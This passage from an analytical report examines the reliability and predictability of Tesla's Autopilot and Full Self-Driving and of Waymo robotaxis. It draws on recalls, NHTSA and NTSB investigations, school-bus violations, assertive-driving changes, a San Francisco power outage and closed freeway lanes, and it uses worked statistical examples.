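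(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The driver can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% per trip, or one failure in roughly 330 trips. At two trips a day, 1,000 trips take more than 16 months, and the system might still fail every five or six months on average. To rule out a rate above one failure in 100,000 trips, the driver would need about 300,000 trips without a failure, or about 410 years of driving. Yet at that rate, two million cars making two trips a day would have 40 failures a day in total. A regulator that collects reports from all the cars can therefore detect the problem, even though almost none of the drivers will ever experience it.

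The calculation also covers only the kinds of trip the driver has taken. If ten of the 1,000 trips were in fog or low sun, the driver can rule out only failure rates above about 26% in those conditions. If none were on a dusty road, the record provides no direct evidence about dust.

Even the clean record may be less informative than it seems. A careful driver who brakes whenever a truck pulls across the road does not find out whether the car would have stopped by itself. A software update can also change how the car behaves, so some of the 1,000 trips may be evidence about an older system.

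A driver who has had 1,000 good trips with Autopilot can reasonably expect the next one to go well. But it would be a mistake to stop watching for that reason, because a single failure can be fatal. This driver may also find it harder to keep watching than one who has had ten good trips.

### The 2023 recall

Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about two million, on 12 December 2023. It conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" (quoted in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The word "misuse" puts much of the responsibility on drivers, but NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which means the designer should plan for it.

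NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes how the recall changed the software. The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter attention requirements as it approached traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. On two models, Tesla enlarged the warnings and moved them higher on the screen. Tesla also added an optional setting to address the mode confusion. With it on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably.

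NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, by the end of 2025. That figure does not show whether the remedy worked, and recalls do not always fix the problem. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it.

NHTSA had early doubts about the Tesla recall and opened a review of the remedy on the day it closed EA22002. It already knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the remedy: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides of the steering. When its engineers tested the new software with the cabin camera covered, they could not detect any difference in when the warnings began. The setting that addressed mode confusion was off by default on the recalled cars, and drivers could turn it on or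 off while driving. The drivers most likely to confuse the modes would probably not look for the setting in a menu.

Twenty crashes are not enough to tell whether the recall reduced the risk, because the crash rate also depends on how far people drove with the new software. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow it to compare crash rates. It also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning and another to reduce high-speed crashes in turning lanes. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026. Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026).

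### Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route, make turns, change lanes and park, but the driver still has to supervise it. It handles many more situations than Autopilot, so it is a useful test of whether greater adaptability makes a system harder to predict. A driver can summarise Autopilot as a system that stays in its lane and keeps its distance, but would struggle to describe as briefly what FSD will do at an unfamiliar junction.

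In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, cars entered junctions on a red light and hit other vehicles. Tesla had not responded to the investigation at the time, but it updated the software that week.

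Another investigation concerns whether drivers know when FSD cannot see the road clearly. FSD relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, that raised doubts about whether it does. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

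Tesla started work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the glare problem, but as of March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency also thought that limits in Tesla's data might have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

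In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla in July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Clearer instructions could correct the second misunderstanding by explaining whose job it is to intervene. But a driver cannot easily tell how much glare is impairing a camera, so only the car can provide a timely warning. If the detection system misses the problem, the driver gets no warning when one is most needed.

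These cases show that a more capable system can still surprise its drivers, but not that FSD surprises them more often than Autopilot did. Comparing the two would require counting surprises per mile on similar roads, including those that drivers caught in time.

Serious crashes have continued. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. By then NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving such systems since 2016, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used partly redacted federal records to report further deaths in November. A system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash, and the redactions make it harder for the public to learn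 the cause.

### Rulings on the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

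In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both of Tesla's names were misleading, but it softened the proposed penalties and gave the company 60 days to deal with "Autopilot", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

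Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The insurance institute's surveys make confusion plausible, but they do not show what the name alone led Tesla's customers to believe. A stronger test would be to show similar buyers the same system under different names and ask them what it can do.

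Europe may provide a rough version of that test. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, Germany's transport ministry supported EU-wide approval of FSD in October 2026 and said Tesla had offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers remain responsible. *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (The News International, 2026) reports that within days Tesla was using "Assisted Driving" in several European markets. Researchers could now compare what European and American drivers expect, although differences in driving rules and software would complicate the result.

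A more modest name may lower drivers' expectations in all conditions, which would improve their calibration if they had been too confident. It does much less for resolution, because a driver who reads "Assisted Driving" on the screen knows to keep watching but has no way of knowing that the system may be much less reliable when the sun is low.

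## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

A robotaxi has no human driver, so a clearer name or a better warning cannot close the gap between what people expect and what the car does, as it might for a Tesla driver. The people who need to know what the car will do are outside it, and around a school bus many of them are children. The rule is also unusually clear. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from its side) extended, and to wait until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does not dispute the rule. Parents, police and engineers all want the same behaviour, so the remaining question is whether a company can technically make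 every car in its fleet follow the rule every time.

### The Atlanta video and the first investigation

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

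NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency listed only this one incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and it thought there had probably been others.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had already recorded several violations by Waymo cars. Cameras on the stop arms of all its buses, in place since 2016, caught 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025 when Education Week (2026) asked them in January, although a Reuters report the following November gave only six.

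### Why the cars set off again

Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December. The company explained that its cars had slowed or stopped for the school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo had designed the software to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature had been there for some time without making cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. The company traced the change to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and altered how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a correctly waiting car might be in the school bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the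 road.

Making room for a bus is useful at many ordinary bus stops, where a car that could only stop and wait would be a nuisance. In this case, that flexibility overrode the rule for stopped school buses, which allows none. The fault also arose from a combination of features, so engineers who tested the new prediction method on its own could easily have missed it. The filing does not connect the fault to Waymo's more assertive driving style.

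Waymo's explanation probably does not cover every violation. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among the 12. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the software release. Waymo did not say in the filing what caused the violations outside the 12.

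The company's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles (recall 25E084). Waymo owns all of them and had already updated them, so they needed no further repair. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

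### Violations after the fix

On 20 November the Austin district complained that five violations had occurred since Waymo wrote to it about the problem on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These violations are weak evidence that the software update failed, because the district's video record at that point ended on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the update. Some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software.

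Later violations are harder to explain away. By mid-January 2026, the district's total had reached 24 violations. The NTSB, which had opened its own investigation, was also looking into an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

One of the January cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided Austin street. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the adjacent lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the company's cars: "is this a school bus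 with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the driver behind it.

The software followed the rule until a human agent wrongly told it that the rule did not apply. Given that answer, changing how it ranked staying put against clearing the way would not have helped. Consulting a person is a common safeguard when software is uncertain, but here it led directly to the violation. Even a rule this explicit can fail in ways that the last repair did not address, and no list of such situations is complete.

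The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered wrongly or what the agent could see. It is also not known how many of the other incidents involved remote staff. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and to supply video of any such involvement. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. The safety researcher Philip Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final NTSB report will probably take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation.

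On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

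Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, the company also said it would welcome further talks on how recall procedures should work for software that changes over time. A recall query does not mean NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate, and the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

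### Counts without the number of buses met

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The fault had been widespread for only about two months when Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed before the recall query. A count of violations is weak evidence of how well the cars behave without a measure of exposure, in this case the number of stopped school buses they met.

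Suppose Waymo's cars committed 20 violations before the fix and 30 after it, so 60% came after. The table uses only invented figures to show how much depends on the missing number.

| | Before the fix | After the fix, if the cars met many buses | After the fix, if they met few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met | 10,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Violation rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 333 |

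The fix cut the violation rate by three-quarters if the cars encountered 60,000 stopped school buses afterward, but the rate rose by half if they encountered 10,000. In either case, a regulator could truthfully report that most violations came after the fix. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but no figure appears to be public.

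Austin's record allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the same cameras were running throughout. They recorded 19 violations up to 14 November, about 1.5 a week, and five more in the next two months. Those two months included about three weeks of school holidays, so the later rate was roughly 0.9 per week of term. This apparent improvement could be due to chance. At the old rate, the cameras would have caught about nine violations on average in that much term time, but they would still have caught five or fewer about one time in seven. The comparison also assumes that Waymo's cars met buses equally often in both periods.

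Waymo's statement about citations is stronger evidence than it may seem, at least for Austin. Austin had perhaps 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026. If violations had continued at 0.9 a week, the city's school bus cameras would have caught about 18. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for no citations at all, provided that the cameras were working, the district was still issuing citations and Waymo was still driving there at school hours. Bot Mutiny could not verify the statement.

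In other cities, an absence of citations is much weaker evidence that the cars stop for school buses. A car gets a citation only if a camera, a police officer or a witness catches it, so the same driving could produce many documented violations in one city and none in another. Education Week reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, but The Verge Today suggests that Austin's cameras may partly explain why so many of the known cases come from that city.

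Even a perfect record should be reported with the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. If Waymo's cars passed none illegally in 100,000 encounters, that would rule out only violation rates above about 1 in 33,000, by the calculation used earlier for Autopilot. The cars can log these encounters, so Waymo could probably settle much of the argument by publishing the records.

### Comparison with human drivers

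Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall report includes no figures.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks bus drivers in many states to count illegal passes on a single day, then scales up the result. Its 2023 survey implied more than 43 million illegal passes in a school year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one for every 75,000 miles. At the same rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would illegally pass about 27 stopped buses a week, compared with the 1.5 a week that Austin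 was recording before the fix.

This comparison makes Waymo look better than it should, though. The 27 would be spread over every city where Waymo operates, while the 1.5 comes from one of them. Bus drivers were asked to look out for human offenders, whereas many of Waymo's violations may have gone unrecorded. Robotaxis also drive late at night, when no school buses are out. The human estimate also can't show what proportion of drivers break the rule, because bus drivers count the cars that pass them illegally but not the cars that stop. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January had human drivers, but one morning on one street can't show that proportion either.

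Even if Waymo's cars break the rule less often than people do, the public might reasonably judge them more harshly. Human drivers make mistakes for many separate reasons, such as looking at a phone or being late for work. Cars that run the same program share its faults, so if one car mishandles a bus stop, the next may too. A shared program can also be corrected quickly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But this ability gives people grounds to expect more from the company. Once Waymo knows about a fault, a parent may see each further violation as the result of Waymo's decision to keep the cars on the road.

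Koopman made that objection in a newsletter that The Verge Today quotes. Waymo might like the odds, he wrote, "but it is not their gamble to make." His complaint is about who has the right to take the risk, so evidence that human drivers are worse does not fully answer it. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are the standard. The average in a national survey includes drivers who ignore stop arms, while the UN regulation's benchmark is a competent driver, who would stop.

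In its November letter, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The suspension would in effect have narrowed the cars' operational design domain to exclude most encounters with school buses, without relying on a software fix, but it would have removed more than eight hours of service each school day. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, thought suspending service for 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon would be enough. Waymo refused to suspend service, and the district repeated its request in January after further violations.

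## Waymo's change from cautious to assertive driving

People agree that a car should stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, but they disagree about how soon it should move off once a pedestrian has walked past its front bumper, or which car should go first when two reach a junction together. In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively in such situations, which pleased some people and alarmed others.

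### From always yielding to "confidently assertive"

For years, Waymo's cars were the most polite on San Francisco's roads, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, 2025). When a Waymo reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it would let the other car go first. It could also get stuck behind a double-parked vehicle for several minutes.

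By June 2025, Waymo's cars were hesitating less. William Riggs, an engineering professor who studies them, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter for a ride, and the car started rolling before a pedestrian had fully cleared the crossing. Most human drivers do this even though it technically breaks the rules, according to SFist, which relayed the Chronicle's findings.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that were too passive disrupted traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break either the rule against crossing a double yellow line or the rule against obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars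 now go around the truck.

Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown because they were not agile enough. She now takes them there, although they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a human driver would. Marc Schreiber preferred the old style. At a crossing, a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it, and he correctly guessed that somebody had changed the programming.

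Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in September after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. An operator apologised through the car's speaker. California law did not yet allow the officers to ticket a car without a driver. Ludwick would not discuss particular violations but said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

These accounts show that the driving changed and that some people noticed. They come from a few people in one area, so we can't tell from them how often the new style surprises people.

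### Predictable to whom?

David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, said the company had expected a trade-off between following every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but found none. He argued that the change made the cars easier to predict, because an assertive driver blends in and does what people expect of other humans on the road (Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* quotes him more fully). Schreiber's experience seems to contradict this, but both men could be right, because they are talking about people who had learned to expect different things.

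Suppose that the cautious software waits until a pedestrian reaches the kerb at 95% of crossings, while the assertive software moves off early at 80% of them. A visitor who has never seen a Waymo assumes that it drives like a person and will move early. A resident who has walked in front of hundreds of them expects it to wait. With these invented figures, their predictions are correct this often:

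| | Cautious software | Assertive software |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor, who expects the car to move early | 5% | 80% |
| Resident, who expects the car to wait | 95% | 20% |
| Resident who has learned the new style | Not applicable | 80% |

The update makes the car much more predictable for the visitor and much less predictable for the resident. If equal numbers of each use the crossing, average predictability is 50% both before and after the update. Margines's argument is strongest in a city where Waymo has just arrived and weakest in San Francisco, where people had years to learn the old style.

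The two kinds of wrong prediction also differ in how dangerous they are. A visitor who expects a cautious car to move hangs back and loses a few seconds, but a resident who expects an assertive car to wait may step in front of it. An update could therefore make crossing the street more dangerous for a while, even if people predict the cars as well on average as before.

The resident can learn the new style, but in this example her predictions are still less accurate than they used to be. Bindley's account of four-way stops suggests that the real cars changed in a similar way. In KRWG's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), she said that a Waymo used to be certain to let the other driver go in a tie. Now a Waymo that arrives first is "more likely" to go than it was before. Someone who knew the cars well can therefore no longer predict their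 behavior at these stops as reliably. The resident could make better predictions by working out what the car responds to, such as how far across the road she is, but that requires a more complicated mental model.

Waymo's change therefore gives some support to the idea that adapting to more situations makes a system harder to predict, though mainly for people who had already learned its simpler behaviour. Researchers could test this by showing visitors and residents videos of Waymo cars at crossings, pausing each video just before the car moves or waits, and asking what the car will do next.

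Waymo regularly updates its software without notifying pedestrians of what has changed. Schreiber found out about the change by being startled. What residents learn about how the cars drive may therefore be out of date by next year.

### What people want as riders and as pedestrians

Better predictions would not settle whether a car should start moving while someone is still on the crossing, because the rider saves time while the pedestrian bears the risk. The same person may also want different things on different days, or conflicting things at once. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a complete stop on an empty street, and that she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe. But she does not entirely trust the car to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

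Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found a starker version of this conflict in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). They asked people to imagine a driverless car that could avoid killing several pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would make that sacrifice, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

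Participants also disliked the idea of the government requiring cars to minimise total deaths. They rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median was 59 without such a requirement and 21 with one. The researchers warned that regulation could backfire, because people who refused to buy the cars would miss out on any safety benefits.

Cars will hardly ever face such a clear-cut choice, and people answering a survey risk nothing. But the results suggest that the car the public approves of could differ in design from the car it wants to use. A manufacturer that sells rides has a commercial reason to favour the rider, since pedestrians don't pay. Regulators can give more weight to what pedestrians want, though any rule for combining conflicting preferences has limits.

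### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

Even people who disagreed about assertive driving could agree that a car should not block an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car first asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for an answer.

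The cars coped for several hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road.

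Referring a question to a remote operator is sensible when one car is uncertain, but it can fail when hundreds are uncertain at once. Suppose ten operators each need 40 seconds to answer a question, so together they can handle 900 an hour. On a normal day they receive 300 an hour and answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises the number to 1,200, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the next car will wait ten minutes (150 ÷ 900 of an hour), even though every car is doing what its designers intended. These figures are invented because, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car.

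Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo said that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it could not always tell whether a car had needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

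*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) measures the disruption differently, listing 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven incidents.

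Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes had also brought no effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The agency believes its records undercount the problems because staff were too busy to write everything down. It also acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

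Waymo has since created an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell the fleet that a region has lost power. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing that cars notified of an outage no longer need to ask for help at each dark light. This should prevent the same kind of backlog, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most disorderly.

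San Francisco's agencies were more worried about the next emergency, which may not be a power cut. An earthquake could block roads and damage communications as well as traffic lights, and if the cars lost their connection, Waymo might be unable to tell them about the outage. The agencies asked regulators to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans with the city. These tests could reveal problems that testing cars one at a time does not.

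### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars were too hesitant during the power cut and not hesitant enough on freeways in 2026, so making them generally more assertive or more cautious could not have fixed both problems.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, recalled the lanes were "kind of all merging" as the car approached, according to The Washington Times (2026).

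Waymo gave two explanations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. Passengers would usually want the car to swerve away from a hazard, but here swerving could take it towards workers and machinery. In the school-bus fault, a useful behaviour also overrode a more important one, though the recall report does not link the freeway fault to that case or to the assertive driving style.

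Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. That assistance again depends on having enough agents, although a few cars at roadworks should need far fewer of them than a city-wide power cut would.

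Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

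The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

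The incident counts before and after the June update are not enough to tell whether it helped. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three days, and 12 of them were on two of those days. Several cars with the same software probably came to the same closure and made the same mistake. As with the school buses, a fair comparison would also need to account for how many closures the cars encountered.

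To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company has also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The pause should prevent these incidents while it lasts, but it will lengthen some passengers' trips. Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November and had no permanent fix for the closed lanes by the end of the month.

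Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a collision had occurred after a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. A human driver can usually remember an officer's instruction to wait, even when a truck passes between them. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

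### How much safer than human drivers?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The injury figure comes from more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

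Whether that is safe enough depends on what the public demands. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged risks from self-driving cars and others from cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

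These demands can be expressed as percentage reductions in crashes, the form Waymo uses. A car four to five times as safe has 75% to 80% fewer crashes, and one 100 times as safe has 99% fewer. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure (1 ÷ 0.18), and its reported 95% reduction in serious crashes makes them 20 times as safe. Both results exceed the lower standard but fall well short of the higher one.

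Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, identified one reason people set the standard so high. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many of them must be wrong, but a careful, sober driver could be right, and that driver can't tell from Waymo's comparison with people in general how much safer the robotaxi would be.

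The record also provides much less evidence about deaths than about injuries. In the United States, crashes kill roughly 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 270 million miles would involve about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. By the calculation used earlier for Autopilot, Waymo would need about 25 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause 100 times fewer deaths per mile.

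The overall figures show no sign that assertive driving made serious crashes more common. In late 2025, after about 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the later 95% figure includes those miles and is based on the same comparison, Waymo's cars must have done better in the miles added since. But the company also expanded to new cities and changed its software in many other ways, so the improvement is not evidence that assertive driving is safer.

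Crash figures also miss many of the mismatches described here. Schreiber was not hit, and the car that delayed the ambulance could do harm without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, yet the DMV judged them dangerous enough to take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways.

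## Robots that plan to behave as people expect

When Waymo changed how its cars drove, the people around them had to notice the change and adjust. Robotics researchers have tried to address mismatches between what a robot does and what people expect while the robot is still deciding what to do. Its planning program then needs an estimate of people's expectations that it can compare with its plans.

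### One task, two models

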